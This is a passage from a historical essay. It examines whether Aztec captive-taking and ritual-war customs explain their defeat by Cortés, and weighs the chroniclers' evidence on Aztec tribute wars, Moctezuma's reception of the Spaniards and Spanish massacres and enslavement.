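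Isaac argues that the Aztecs tried to conquer these states and failed. The states were worth conquering, since their valleys were fertile and Cholula was one of the great markets of central Mexico. But the Aztecs normally faced three allied armies defending mountainous home ground, behind forts and a frontier settled with refugees from the empire. They also had rebellions to put down and other strong enemies to watch. On this view, Moctezuma could not admit weakness to Spaniards who had arrived with Tlaxcalan allies. Isaac thinks it likely that later writers took the whole story about training and victims from what Moctezuma told the Spaniards.

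The Tlaxcalans said much the same. In Bernal Díaz's account, their lords told Cortés that they had survived because the Aztecs' unwilling subjects warned them of attacks. Muñoz Camargo knew the theory that Moctezuma had kept the Tlaxcalans "like quail in a cage" and rejected it. He wrote that the two peoples hated each other too much even to intermarry, and that the lords of Tlaxcala would not otherwise have joined the Spaniards so eagerly. He had an interest in making Tlaxcala look unconquerable and its alliance with Cortés look natural. He was also inconsistent, since he says elsewhere that Moctezuma had not wanted to destroy the Tlaxcalans until they killed Tlacahuepan. Still, for the years after 1500, the Aztecs' failure to conquer Tlaxcala explains the battles better than training or a need for victims. Hassig's explanation is compatible with this, since a state that cannot take a mountain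 stronghold may settle for wearing it down.

### What "ritual" can mean here

Calling a battle "ritual" may mean that the fighters surrounded it with ceremony, that they kept to agreed rules, or that they fought only for the rite. Evidence of ceremony or rules is not evidence that they fought only for the rite.

Pedersen retells an episode from Durán's account of the later war with Chalco that has all the outward marks of a flower war. After five days of fighting, the Chalca asked for a truce and invited the Aztecs back to the same field five days later, to honour their god with Aztec blood. Moctezuma I vowed Chalca blood in return and ordered his men to take prisoners. He also armed boys as old as twelve and had captains lead them into view during the battle to look like a fresh army. The Chalca retreated. Pedersen counts this as a probable flower war, though the trick makes him uneasy.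 But Moctezuma was trying to subdue Chalco, and an appointed day and a sacred vow did not stop him from winning by deception, which Clendinnen thought would have made a victory worthless.

The exchanges between enemy rulers also combined courtesy with policy. Muñoz Camargo says that during truces the lords of Tenochtitlan and Texcoco secretly sent gold, cloth, cacao and salt to the lords of Tlaxcala. Isaac sees these gifts as diplomacy, which gave both sides time to recover and a chance to negotiate. Durán says that the rulers hid their meetings so that commoners would not suspect that common men were dying for the sake of their rulers' friendships.

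Declercq thinks this misses what was special about the flower war. In his view, peoples who refused to marry each other used capture instead to bring outsiders into their society. A captor called his prisoner his beloved son, and the prisoner called him his beloved father. The custom is well attested, but Declercq acknowledges it was not limited to flower wars. He also cites a story in which the men of Huexotzinco killed their Mexica wives when they felt Moctezuma had failed to help them against Tlaxcala, so at least one flower-war enemy did intermarry with the Mexica.

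### What could have carried over to 1519

If warriors followed special rules in a flower war, they did so with opponents who followed them too. A Mexica noble who freed a Chalca noble in 1376 could hope for the same treatment, and when the fighting became bitter, both sides stopped freeing nobles. Cortés had no such understanding with the Aztecs, and nothing in the Chalco case suggests that they would have offered one to a stranger who had seized their ruler.

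A habit could have carried over more easily, through training. Young men who learned to fight in battles without missiles, where the aim was to overpower one opponent, might have fought the Spaniards the same way without thinking about it. That would support the captive argument, but only if Aztec warriors were still fighting such battles shortly before 1519. The last recorded ones are the campaigns of 1512 to 1518. Many of the men who later fought Cortés must have learned to fight in those campaigns, but the chroniclers remembered them for the number of men killed.

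## Wars that ended in tribute, and what the Aztecs expected in 1519

Soustelle thought the Aztecs lost because they expected a war to end in a bargain over tribute, regardless of how their warriors fought. He could be right only if Aztec wars usually did end that way, and if Moctezuma II expected the same of Cortés.

### From grievance to terms

An Aztec war of expansion usually began with a complaint. Isaac calls the killing of merchants a frequent pretext, and such killings set off the campaigns against Coaixtlahuaca in Oaxaca. According to World History Encyclopedia, a city could also give offence by refusing tribute or by failing to send representatives to an important ceremony in Tenochtitlan. Ambassadors then reminded its rulers of the consequences of defeat and offered peace in return for a reasonable tribute and acceptance of the supremacy of the Aztec gods.

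A city had good reason to submit peacefully. Isaac cites several sixteenth-century authors who say that cities that did so paid less tribute than those the army had to conquer. The Aztecs gave up some income this way but saved the cost of a campaign.

If the city refused, the armies fought, and by convention the attackers had won once they sacked the main temple. The losers then offered tribute. Isaac finds this ending repeatedly in the chronicles, and the victors often left the defeated ruler in power. Tezozomoc says that at Chiapan, in the far south, the army released its prisoners when the city gave in and left the next towns to supply victims. In Durán's harsher account, the Aztecs tied up the city's priests and officials and set fire to the temple.

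An offer of tribute did not oblige the victors to stop. Tezozomoc describes one of Moctezuma II's wars in which the Otomi, a people north-west of the capital, pleaded that fewer than a sixth of them were left and promised to pay tribute. In his account, the Aztecs answered that all the Otomi must die, and went on killing them while they begged again. Soustelle was right about how these wars usually ended, but the victors decided when to accept terms. They had an interest in accepting, because only survivors could pay tribute.

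### The revolt of Cuetlaxtla

The lords of Cuetlaxtla, a city near the Gulf coast that had already submitted to the empire, murdered imperial envoys, and Moctezuma I sent an army. In Durán's account, which Martin follows, the battle was brief and the townspeople, who had not supported the war, surrendered. The Aztecs executed the rebel lords, spared everyone else and raised the tribute. Martin points out that they could have sacked the city and taken its people captive.

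Other accounts of the Gulf rebellions are much bloodier. In Tezozomoc's, Moctezuma first ordered the destruction of the towns that had stopped paying tribute. His counsellors persuaded him to kill only half the people and make the other half pay double. Isaac also cites a passage in Durán in which Cuetlaxtla's army agrees to a large tribute after seeing its cities sacked and its people massacred, though this passage may describe an earlier war.

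The chroniclers disagree about how many people the Aztecs killed on the Gulf coast, and Martin's example is too mild to represent all of these campaigns. But in every version, the survivors owed more tribute than before. According to Isaac, doubling the tribute was a regular penalty for revolt. Even a ruler whose envoys had been murdered usually wanted the city to resume paying tribute, although the Aztecs sometimes emptied a town and resettled it, as at Oztoman.

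### What the provinces owed

Two pictorial tribute rolls, the *Matrícula de Tributos* and part of the Codex Mendoza, hold the best evidence for what the empire wanted from its subjects. Of the 38 provinces, 21 sent maize, beans, amaranth and chia, enough by Martin's account to feed 200,000 people. All but two provinces sent cloth. Some owed gold, feathers, cacao or rubber, but only Tepeacac owed captives.

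Martin argues that captives would appear more often in the tribute rolls if they had mattered as much as historians once believed. He suggests that Durán may have meant slaves, many of them criminals or debtors, when he wrote that subject cities routinely sent captives.

This is strong evidence of what the state demanded of its subjects, but much weaker evidence of what happened in battle, because the rolls record regular deliveries, not the prisoners that the armies themselves brought home. Tepeacac was also unusually well placed to supply captives, since it lay close to Tlaxcala, Huexotzinco and Cholula.

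The rolls do support Soustelle's account of how wars ended. Isaac thinks that Tenochtitlan and Texcoco had come to depend on food from the provinces, certainly for their growing nobility and to some extent for everyone else. A capital that relied on other cities' harvests could not routinely destroy those cities without endangering its own food supply.

### Rule through local lords

Leaving local rulers in place saved the empire most of the cost of governing, because those rulers kept order among their own people. Imperial officials collected the tribute. The Aztecs imposed more direct control in only a few places, including Cuetlaxtla.

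Conrad and Demarest called this "conquest without consolidation". Martin thinks they underrate how consolidated the empire was, because revolts were less frequent than one would expect if fear alone had held it together. He adds that by the early sixteenth century Mexica officials directly ran many of the old Tepanec cities near the capital.

Even so, the empire was easy to split. Most subject cities still had their own rulers and soldiers, so they could switch to a new overlord without first building a government. Some lords had good reason to switch. The Annals of Cuauhtitlan record that under Moctezuma II, even a mild complaint about tribute could lead to the execution of a lord and his whole family.

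The Aztecs had exploited local divisions themselves. The archaeologist Gerardo Gutiérrez infers from a painted cloth that when they entered a long-running war in eastern Guerrero in 1486, they allied with one side and used its help to get round the other's fortifications. Cortés did something similar on the coast in 1519. Bernal Díaz writes that Cortés persuaded the terrified Totonac lords to imprison Moctezuma's tribute collectors when they arrived, and to stop paying tribute.

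Aztec restraint after victory therefore helped Cortés, since it left subject cities strong enough to join him. But this explains the support of the Totonacs and the faction in Texcoco much better than that of Tlaxcala, his most important ally, which the Aztecs had never conquered. Garrisoning every city would also have required a standing army, which the Aztecs did not have.

### An offer of yearly tribute

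World History Encyclopedia repeats the political version of the captive argument. It also says, wrongly, that the Aztecs avoided surprise attacks, though the same article describes Aztec soldiers pretending to flee and hiding in covered trenches. The political argument fits many Aztec wars, but it doesn't show that Moctezuma expected the Spaniards to behave the same way.

The most direct evidence that he did is a passage in Cortés's second letter, reproduced by Fitch (2004) in *Moctezuma Sends Gold to the Spaniards*. While Cortés was fighting Tlaxcala, six Aztec lords came to his camp with about two hundred men. They said Moctezuma wished to become the emperor's subject and would pay a yearly tribute of gold, silver, precious stones, slaves and cotton cloth. In return they asked Cortés to stay away, saying the country was very barren.

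If the report is accurate, Moctezuma offered Cortés, before their two sides had fought a battle, much the same terms that his own ambassadors demanded of weaker cities. But the word "subject" may be Cortés's own, since he needed Moctezuma to be a vassal. Bernal Díaz noticed that people in New Spain usually sent presents when they negotiated peace. Moctezuma may only have been opening talks, or playing for time.

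Rulers who knew nothing of Aztec customs have also tried to buy off invaders. English kings paid Viking fleets to leave because they could see that the raiders wanted silver. Moctezuma had reports of how much the Spaniards wanted gold, and he could have concluded that gold would satisfy them. In that case, he would have expected the Spaniards to have a limited aim because of what he knew about them, whereas Soustelle's argument holds only if he expected it because he could not imagine another kind of war.

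### Why Moctezuma let Cortés in

Moctezuma's decision to receive the Spaniards as guests on 8 November is harder to explain than the gifts. In *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán*, Molina Villeta (2024) surveys historians' explanations and lists Todorov and Thomas among those who portray Moctezuma as docile, superstitious and terrified of Cortés.

The Florentine Codex is the main support for this view. *Moctezuma's Messengers Greet Cortes* (Fitch, 2004) describes how the envoys board Cortés's ship, kiss the earth before him, address him as a god and dress him in a turquoise serpent mask with quetzal feathers. Later in the codex, Moctezuma tells Cortés that he has come to his own seat, which Moctezuma has only been keeping for him.

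These speeches were written down decades later, when the story of the white gods was already circulating. The costume is also ambiguous, because the Mexica dressed men as gods before sacrificing them. But even if the whole account were true, it would not support Soustelle. A ruler who believed a god had come back for his throne would not have expected a limited war, or perhaps any war. This reading supports Todorov's theory that the Mexica misunderstood the Spaniards, without assuming that they expected a limited war.

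Others see the welcome as a display of superiority. Aztec rulers had long invited their enemies to ceremonies in the capital. Tezozomoc says their envoys promised these visitors complete safety and named Huitzilopochtli as the guarantor. The hosts lodged them in fine palaces, gave them presents and escorted them back to the frontier. Cortés reports that the empire's vassal lords had houses in the city and lived there for part of each year. When Moctezuma put the Spaniards in the palace of his father, Axayacatl, he may have been treating them as enemies under truce or as possible clients.

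That reading does assume a limit, but on how guests behave rather than on how battles are fought. A host who gives safe conduct assumes that his guests will not seize him in his own city. Yet the Spaniards had just massacred people in Cholula, where they had also been guests. If Moctezuma still trusted the custom, he did so despite recent evidence. He may instead have relied on the tens of thousands of Mexica who surrounded his visitors.

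A third possibility is that Moctezuma wanted to study and control the Spaniards. *What really happened when Cortez met Montezuma*, a page on the school history site History Skills, mentions this view, but the painters Moctezuma had sent to the coast are better evidence for it. Tezozomoc also describes Aztec rulers questioning foreign envoys about their people, houses and temples. In Molina Villeta's summary, Restall goes further and thinks that Moctezuma manipulated a mediocre Cortés and regarded him as one more specimen for his zoo. Molina Villeta finds this as simplistic as the legend it replaces. Moctezuma could have gathered intelligence on the Spaniards without expecting them to show restraint, since a ruler might be especially keen to watch dangerous strangers closely.

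Moctezuma could also have been waiting for a better time and place to fight. According to World History Encyclopedia, the Aztec campaign season traditionally began at the winter solstice, when the harvest was in. Cortés marched inland in August and reached the capital in early November, so many of the men in the levy would still have been in the fields. The city was also a good place to trap an army. Bernal Díaz says the Tlaxcalans warned Cortés about its causeways, where the Mexica could lift the bridges and cut off anyone between them. Many Spaniards died on one of those causeways the following summer. On this reading, Moctezuma expected no limits on the war and let the Spaniards in so that he could destroy them.

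The evidence for such a plan is circumstantial, and the solstice passed without an attack. If Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner six days after arriving, as he claimed, that would explain why no attack came. But the historian Francis Brooks, whom Molina Villeta cites, doubts the date. He thinks Cortés would have written to the king at once if he had controlled the city, and that the arrest may have happened only when Narváez arrived in April 1520. If Brooks is right, Moctezuma was free for about five months and did not attack, and the harvest cannot explain most of that delay.

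### An alliance with a distant overlord

Molina Villeta himself thinks the two men made a pact. In his view, Moctezuma knew he could kill the Spaniards, but also that thousands more would follow and might be less friendly than Cortés. He relies partly on petitions by Moctezuma's descendants, which historians have seldom used. In 1547 Juan Cano, husband of Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, wrote on her behalf that her father had offered Cortés peace, the land and the city. Cano did not mention an arrest.

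Molina Villeta asks why Isabel, who was never on good terms with Cortés, would have confirmed his story if it was false. Her petition suggests a reason, since she was asking the Crown for her father's property, and the daughter of a loyal vassal had a better claim than the daughter of an enemy. Molina Villeta adds that Cortés was already dead when the petition was signed, but the date he gives, 2 November, is a month before Cortés died. The clearest statement of Moctezuma's supposed reasoning comes from a Jesuit descendant born in 1619, a century after the events.

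This explanation is the closest to Soustelle's. An alliance made sense for Moctezuma only if he thought a distant emperor would take tribute and leave him on his throne, as Moctezuma did with the rulers subject to him. He could have reached that view by judging Spain by the standards of his own empire, or by weighing the danger of a second, larger invasion. In the second case, he hoped Spain would limit its demands but wasn't sure it would.

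Moctezuma may not have relied on diplomacy alone. In 1519 an Aztec tribute collector named Qualpopoca killed several Spaniards near the coast. Cortés had him and fifteen other nobles burned in public, and wrote that they had first confessed to acting on Moctezuma's orders. A confession from condemned men is poor evidence, especially since Cortés used the killings to justify arresting Moctezuma. If it was true, Moctezuma was offering the Spaniards friendship while having some of them killed. This would have been consistent with his treatment of Tlaxcala, whose lords he sent secret gifts between battles.

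If Moctezuma expected terms, that could have affected Mexica policy only until May 1520. After the massacre at Toxcatl, the Mexica tried to destroy the Spaniards in the city and then on the road to Tlaxcala. Clendinnen suggests that they relaxed once the survivors had escaped, but this assumes a different expectation, that a beaten enemy would stay away.

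## Whether the Spaniards fought to annihilate

Writers who contrast Spanish killing with Aztec captive-taking often say that the Spaniards fought a war of annihilation. "Annihilation" can mean that they killed opponents in combat whom they could have captured, sought a decisive battle to destroy the enemy's army, terrorised civilians, or set out to destroy a whole people. An army can do one of these without the others. For example, a commander who starves a city is avoiding battle, and one who massacres a town may hope that the next will surrender without a fight.

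The tactical version of the captive argument requires only that the Spaniards killed in combat. Soustelle's political version requires that they meant to end the Aztec state, whatever they did to its people.

### Hanson's Western way of war

In *Carnage and Culture* (2001), Victor Davis Hanson uses the fighting for Tenochtitlan as one of nine battles to show how Western armies have fought since ancient Greece. Publishers Weekly's review quotes his central claim, that Western war is "so lethal precisely because it is so amoral". In his view, Western soldiers followed military necessity and seldom let ritual, religion or ethics hold them back. He thinks the Greeks invented the short, head-on clash of infantry that decides a war, and that later Western armies kept fighting this way. Clements, in an admiring review of the book, sums up the tradition as "shock infantry and battle of annihilation".

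Hanson argues that Western culture made the West's armies deadly. Hosler (2007), in *Blink and You'll Miss it*, lists political freedom and the open debate of strategy among the cultural features Hanson means. Hanson thinks these advantages let Western armies survive bad generals and inferior numbers. He offers his nine battles as examples of general traits, not as laws. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, part of an American textbook, takes a similar view of the conquest and calls the Spaniards' "concept of war" perhaps their most fundamental military advantage.

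Cannae, one of the nine battles, fits the theory badly. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army there in 216 BC, and History News Network's *Victor Davis Hanson* points out that the Romans then avoided pitched battle with him in Italy for fourteen years. They harassed him, gave ground, wore him down and eventually won the war.

John Lynn, a historian of the wars of Louis XIV, wrote *Battle* (2003) partly to refute Hanson. According to Book and Sword's *Some thoughts on John Lynn's "Battle"* (2015), Lynn largely accepts Hanson's picture of early Greece but finds the later record "full of gaps". Armies of free, property-owning citizens are hard to find in Europe after Augustus, the first Roman emperor. Medieval commanders who wanted ancient advice read Vegetius, a late Roman author whose taste for subtlety put him closer to Chinese writers on war than to the Greek phalanx. When Europeans revived the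 phalanx in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, kings filled it with poor and desperate men. Decisive battles did not dominate European war between the middle of the Roman imperial period and Napoleon.

If Lynn is right, Cortés's men had not inherited an unbroken habit of decisive battle from the Greeks. Lynn too thinks that a society's values shape how it fights (Wavell Room 2023), so on his view they could still have fought in a distinctively Spanish way. The obvious Spanish model was the conquest of Granada between 1482 and 1492, which consisted mostly of raids, burnt crops and sieges. Málaga held out until it had to surrender unconditionally in 1487, and King Ferdinand enslaved most of its people. The city of Granada negotiated in 1491, and the Crown promised its people that they could keep their property and their religion, but broke the promise about religion within ten years.

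### Siege, battle and prisoners

In Hanson's own account, the fighting at Tenochtitlan was much slower than a decisive battle. On a page of his book that Thingfinder's *Cuauhtémoc, the Aztec Odysseus* (2017) reproduces, the attackers cross the causeways each day, destroy another block or two, kill hundreds of defenders and withdraw to their camps at night. If they go in too far, they risk being cut off and wiped out.

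Cortés had prepared for the siege in the same piecemeal way. Espino López (2021), in *Canibalismo, masacres y esclavismo en las campañas cortesianas*, describes two campaigns in which Cortés took garrisons and towns one after another so that they could not help the Mexica once he had surrounded the capital. The first, from August to December 1520, was around Tepeacac, between Tlaxcala and the coast, and the second, from January to May 1521, was around the lakes. He fought large open battles when forced to, as at Otumba, but he did not plan to decide the war with one.

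It is easier to show that the Spaniards killed in combat when they might have captured. When they took Itzocan, south of Tlaxcala, Cortés put the Mexica garrison at five or six thousand men, and nearly all of them died. His figure is no more reliable than his others, but nobody describes Spaniards wrestling warriors to the ground to bring them home as captives.

The Spaniards took thousands of prisoners, mostly people who could not fight. Bernal Díaz says that he and his companions wanted women and the young of both sexes, and left the men to the Tlaxcalans because men were harder to guard and put to work. Some of the men were killed instead. Witnesses later accused Cristóbal de Olid, one of Cortés's captains, of picking out 400 captured men of fighting age, killing them, and enslaving the women and children.

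The Spaniards also wanted rulers alive. They had tried to govern the empire through Moctezuma, and before the final assault of 1521 Cortés ordered his men to find and capture Cuauhtemoc, because he expected that to end the war. European soldiers had long spared rich or noble enemies for the ransom. In 1525 Charles V's army captured the king of France at Pavia, and Charles held him until he signed a treaty. Both sides had reason to capture an important man, the Mexica for their god and the Spaniards for money or control. But a Spaniard, unlike a young Mexica, gained nothing by capturing an ordinary soldier.

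### Cholula and Toxcatl

The massacre at Cholula, in October 1519, came before the Spaniards had fought any major battle with the Aztecs. Cortés describes it in his second letter. A woman of the city warned his interpreter that the Cholulans had sent away their families and that an army of Moctezuma's was waiting nearby to kill the Spaniards. Cortés called the city's lords together, tied them up, and gave the signal to attack. His men and their Tlaxcalan allies killed more than three thousand people in two hours. He then released some of the lords, and by the next day, he says, the city was full of women and children again, as if nothing had happened.

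The Nahuatl account in the Florentine Codex mentions no plot by the Cholulans. In it, the Tlaxcalans, who hated Cholula, urge the Spaniards on, and the Spaniards close the entrances to the temple courtyard and kill the unarmed people inside. Las Casas also thought the killing unprovoked, which angered Bernal Díaz, who insisted that the plot was real. Historians still disagree about whether there was one. Even if there was, Cortés trapped and killed a crowd to frighten a city he meant to leave standing, and he was pleased to report how quickly it returned to normal.

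Alvarado's attack on the dancers at Toxcatl the following May served no such purpose. RealClearHistory's *Cortes Didn't Want to Terrorize Tenochtitlan* says the Spaniards trapped unarmed celebrants in the temple precinct and silenced the drum by cutting off the drummer's arms. It quotes a Nahuatl chronicle in which "the blood of the warriors flowed like water". Cortés had hoped to gain the city without a war, but when he returned on 24 June his garrison was starving.

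Alvarado's excuse was the same as Cortés's at Cholula. He said he had learned that the Mexica would attack once the festival was over. According to Bernal Díaz, Cortés told him angrily that it was badly done and a great blunder. In his letter to the emperor, Cortés described the revolt but left out the massacre that caused it. He must have known the massacre would look like a crime or a failure of command. The killing was as ruthless as anything in the war, but it was one frightened or reckless officer's decision, and because of it the Spaniards lost the city and most of their army.

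### Terror as a method

After the flight from Tenochtitlan, terror became a regular part of Spanish strategy. Espino López gathered the evidence from at least eleven chronicles and from testimony at Cortés's *residencia*, the judicial review of his conduct that the Crown opened in 1529.

The chronicler Cervantes de Salazar writes that at Acatzingo, near Tepeacac, Cortés had prisoners thrown from high buildings onto rocks to frighten the rest. Soldiers killed others with lances and pikes, and set dogs on some. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who was on the campaign, testified that in two nearby towns Cortés separated about 2,000 men from 4,000 women and children, had the men killed and enslaved the others. Cortés admitted to some 500 dead in the raids that followed the fall of Tepeacac. Other contemporaries spoke of 15,000 or 20,000 dead and as many enslaved. Espino López thinks Cortés's number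 is too low and the others are exaggerated.

Many of the witnesses were Cortés's enemies, and some repeated hearsay. Vázquez de Tapia described the execution of 2,000 men when he testified against Cortés. In his own account of the war, he says only that the Spaniards fought so hard that the people of the province repented and asked for peace. But Francisco Flores, a witness who approved of the punishments, also said they were meant to frighten the natives so that they would not harm Spaniards or break their promises of peace. Cortés gave the emperor much the same reason for enslaving people. He wanted to frighten the Mexica, and he thought there were so many Indians that only a great and cruel punishment would make them mend their ways.

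The Spaniards branded their slaves on the face with a G, for *guerra*, or war. They set aside a fifth of the slaves for the king, as they did with other plunder, and Cortés also took a fifth. Bernal Díaz complains that the officers kept the best-looking women for themselves, and that they went on cheating even after Cortés promised to sell the captives at public auction. The soldiers had lost most of their gold in the flight from Tenochtitlan, but Cortés could still pay them in slaves.

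The violence worked as Cortés intended. After Itzocan fell, eight or ten distant towns sent messengers to say that they had never killed a Christian or taken up arms against one. He burned temples in towns that resisted, and towns that surrendered asked him first of all to spare theirs. He occupied Xiuhtepec in April 1521 and set fire to it when its leaders did not come to submit within two days. At Cuernavaca, which his men had sacked and partly burned, twenty lords came to ask his pardon, and he gave it. By his account, they said they had come late because they thought that letting him harm them first would atone for their offence and leave him less angry. If he understood them correctly, they rightly expected the punishment to end, as Soustelle would have predicted.

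Espino López concludes that the massacres and enslavement were a way to force towns to surrender and then help fight the Mexica. He thinks fear of the Spaniards was replacing fear of the Aztecs, and he cites the Aztecs' earlier slaughter at Oztoman under Ahuitzotl. Both sides terrorised civilians, for much the same reasons, so terror does little to explain why the Spaniards won.

Restall explains Spanish ruthlessness by the circumstances of the war rather than by culture. The Spaniards were far from home and had only their lives to lose. Native peoples could lose their families and homes, which made them quicker to compromise. He quotes Cortés's remark to the king that his men prevailed partly because "we had to protect our lives". This explains the Spaniards' fighting on the causeways well, but it is a much weaker explanation of the auctions.

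### Rules for making war

Spanish law did set limits on all this. From about 1513 the Crown required its captains to have a document called the *Requerimiento*, or summons, read aloud to native peoples before attacking them. It stated that God had put the pope in charge of all mankind and that a pope had granted these lands to the rulers of Spain. The Spaniards promised to leave the listeners their families and property if they accepted the authority of the Church and the Crown and let priests preach to them. They threatened to make war on those who refused or delayed, enslave them and take their goods, and said the deaths would be the listeners' own fault.

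Few people who heard the Requerimiento can have understood it, and some captains read it where nobody could hear. Las Casas wrote that he did not know whether to laugh or cry at it. Cortés took some care over the formalities. He reports that during his first big fight with the Tlaxcalans he began making his formal demands through interpreters and in front of a notary, and that the Tlaxcalans attacked harder the longer he went on. Before the war on Tepeacac he drew up another document with a notary present, threatening to enslave the people there if they resisted, on the grounds that they were cannibals.

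Cortés did not always observe the legal forms. Andrés de Monjaraz testified at the *residencia* that Cortés had made war "without requiring the Indians" in Texcoco, Tepeacac, Cholula, Oaxtepec and Cuernavaca, and had killed and enslaved many of them. Four other witnesses said this had been the general practice. Accusing him of this would have been pointless if nobody had thought the rule mattered, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that little except military necessity restrained Western soldiers. But the rule saved few lives, and it gave any captain who followed it a legal excuse for whatever he did next.

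The Spaniards suspended their rules when it suited them, as their prohibition on cannibalism shows. On the retreat to Tlaxcala, Cortés sentenced a starving Spaniard to hang for cutting out a dead comrade's liver, but pardoned him when the others begged. A few years later, on his march to Honduras, he had an Indian burned alive for eating human flesh. Between these two events, when he needed the Tlaxcalans, he let them eat enemy dead during the same campaign in which he gave cannibalism as his reason for enslaving the people of Tepeacac. One chronicler surely invented his count of fifty thousand pots of human flesh in one night, but several others agree that Cortés allowed the practice.

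Lynn has a better model for this than Hanson's. He distinguishes a society's discourse about war, which is how its people think and say they ought to fight, from how they actually fight. When the two differ, people may change their ideas, or they may create a special kind of fighting that comes closer to the ideal. Publishers Weekly's review of *Battle* mentions his example of medieval knights, who fought in tournaments while their real wars consisted largely of destructive raids. The milder flower wars could be another example. People may also drop their usual restraints against an enemy who does not share their discourse. Spaniards who called their opponents rebels or cannibals could deny them the protection of the laws of war and still tell themselves that they were respecting those laws.

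### Terms for Tenochtitlan

Cortés says he offered the Mexica peace repeatedly during the siege. In the part of his third letter that Fitch reproduces, he describes a last attempt on the day the city fell. He climbed onto a terrace and asked some nobles he knew why their ruler, Cuauhtemoc, would not come to him, since there was no good reason for them all to die. They fetched the *cihuacoatl*, Cuauhtemoc's highest official, who said Cuauhtemoc would rather die than appear before Cortés. The talks lasted more than five hours. Cortés then told the *cihuacoatl* to go back and prepare his people for war, and said he would fight on until he had destroyed them.

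The people were starving by then. López de Gómara says that they ate twigs and bark and drank brackish water, and that they never wanted peace. Cortés estimated that more than fifty thousand had died of hunger, disease and bad water. He had cut off their food to starve them, and Clendinnen thinks the Mexica saw such a siege as the opposite of war. By Spanish standards it was legitimate as long as the defenders could end it by surrendering, and the offers of peace helped put the blame for the deaths on Cuauhtemoc.

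The offers were still probably sincere. Cortés wanted the city and its people, and he would have lost fewer men if they had surrendered. But Cuauhtemoc had good reason to refuse. The Spaniards had seized Moctezuma while they were his guests, and he had died in their custody. They spared Cuauhtemoc when they captured him, but then tortured him to find out where the missing gold was, and Cortés hanged him in 1525.

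While the nobles were still talking, crowds of men, women and children came out to the Spaniards. Cortés writes that he posted Spaniards in the streets to protect them and told the allied captains to forbid any killing, but that more than fifteen thousand people died that day. He writes that in an assault a day or two earlier, his side "killed and took" more than forty thousand. He says the Spaniards worked harder that day to restrain their allies than to fight the Mexica, but could not stop them because there were only nine hundred Spaniards among a hundred and fifty thousand allies.

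Econlib quotes the historian David Stannard, who wrote that the invading Spanish killed 40,000 people in a single day. He was probably relying on Cortés's figure of 40,000, which includes prisoners, and Cortés blamed his allies for most of the killing.

Cortés had good reason to blame the allies. He had told the emperor that the Mexica were already royal vassals, so the Crown might hold him responsible for massacring people who were surrendering. The killing also left fewer Mexica to work and pay tribute. His claim about numbers is plausible, and the allies had generations of war with Tenochtitlan to avenge. But the killing cannot have surprised him. In January, at Iztapalapa on the lake shore, he had watched the allies kill "right and left" until more than six thousand men, women and children were dead, and he had kept recruiting more allies afterward.

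The letter also undercuts his defence. Later in his account of the last day, he says that the Mexica who still held out suffered more when the allies had "full license" to attack them than from the cannon. He may have meant to protect the refugees while letting the allies loose on the warriors, but the two groups would have been hard to keep apart in a few crowded streets full of corpses. At the least, he used a force he knew he could not control and then blamed it for the result.

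### The end of a state

Hanson (2024), in *Wars of Annihilation*, groups Tenochtitlan with Thebes, Carthage and Constantinople as cities whose fall ended a civilisation. According to Hanson, the Spaniards almost immediately set out to obliterate the Aztecs' "religion, race, and culture", and Cortés assumed that nearly all the people he attacked would become serfs or slaves, or die. But Hanson allows that destruction varies in degree and that some people and customs outlast it.

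He is right that the Spaniards meant to destroy the religion. They also ended the Triple Alliance as an independent power, pulled down most of its capital and made its people subjects of the Crown. But they did not try to exterminate those people. Bernal Díaz says that one of Cortés's first orders to the captive Cuauhtemoc was to have the aqueduct repaired and the dead buried so that the inhabitants could return to the city. The conquerors expected to live on the labour and tribute of Indian towns, which they collected through local lords, as the Aztecs had done. Members of Moctezuma's dynasty governed the Indian population of Mexico City into the 1560s. Epidemics killed far more people in the following century than the war had, and the Spaniards did not want those deaths, because they lost workers and tribute.

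Hanson also says that the concept of an Aztec people disappeared after 1521 and that the fall of the city ended the civilisation of the *altepetl*, the Nahua city-state. The city-states lost their independence, but many survived as self-governing Indian towns whose officials kept records in Nahuatl for more than two centuries. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* describes continuing dispossession and trauma in the Valley of Mexico, but also Indigenous communities that still have some autonomy and a shared identity.

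The Spaniards fought a war of annihilation in the sense that they aimed to destroy the Aztec state and its religion, and used massacre and starvation to do it. Soustelle was right that they would not have settled for tribute. But they did not seek one decisive battle, and they wanted the population alive. Their limits on violence were meant to protect people who submitted, though the limits often failed. They did not protect a warrior who was still fighting, and the tactical version of the captive argument depends on this part of the third premise.

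## What captive-taking cost the Aztecs against the Spaniards

Survivors on both sides described what happened when Aztec warriors got within reach of Spaniards. Four fights between the summer of 1520 and the summer of 1521 are the best test of whether the Aztecs kept trying to take captives when they fought the Spaniards, and whether doing so lost them the war.

### The flight from Tenochtitlan

The Spaniards left the city around midnight on 30 June 1520, in light rain. Sahagún's informants, in *Spaniards Flee Tenochtitlan* (Fitch, 2004), describe them marching in close formation with the Tlaxcalans behind them like a wall. The informants say they crossed three canals before the trouble began at the fourth, but Cortés writes in *Cortes on La Noche Triste or the Night of Sorrows* (Fitch, 2004) that a multitude was attacking by land and water before he reached the second.

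Many of the dead drowned or were killed on the spot. At daybreak the Mexica went out in boats to clear the canals of dead Spaniards, Tlaxcalans and Cempoalans, according to the translation in Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 25*. But some warriors tried to take prisoners. Daniel quotes Bernal Díaz, who remembered thrusting his sword at men "who tried to lay hands on us" as he hurried to get off the causeway. He may have survived because they were trying to grab him rather than strike him. Even so, modern estimates of the Spanish dead start at 800, so the Mexica destroyed most of the Spanish force in a night despite wanting prisoners.

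### Otumba

About a week later, a large Aztec army caught the survivors in the open. The survivors had lost their cannon and were living on maize and wild plants, and nearly all were wounded. In *Spaniards Fight Their Way Back to Tlaxcala* (Fitch, 2004), Cortés writes that the enemy covered the ground on every side and mixed so closely with his men that he could hardly tell enemies from allies, and that he was certain he would die that day.

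Bernal Díaz, in *The Conquest of New Spain*, says the Spanish horsemen had orders to charge at the enemy's faces and ride straight back, and the foot soldiers to drive their swords into the enemy's bellies. The Mexica fought back with lances and two-handed swords, dealing "wounds and death". Cortés does not mention the Mexica seizing anyone. Sahagún's informants remembered mostly their own losses. In Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 27*, the Mexica surround the Spaniards, throw themselves at them and die in great numbers.

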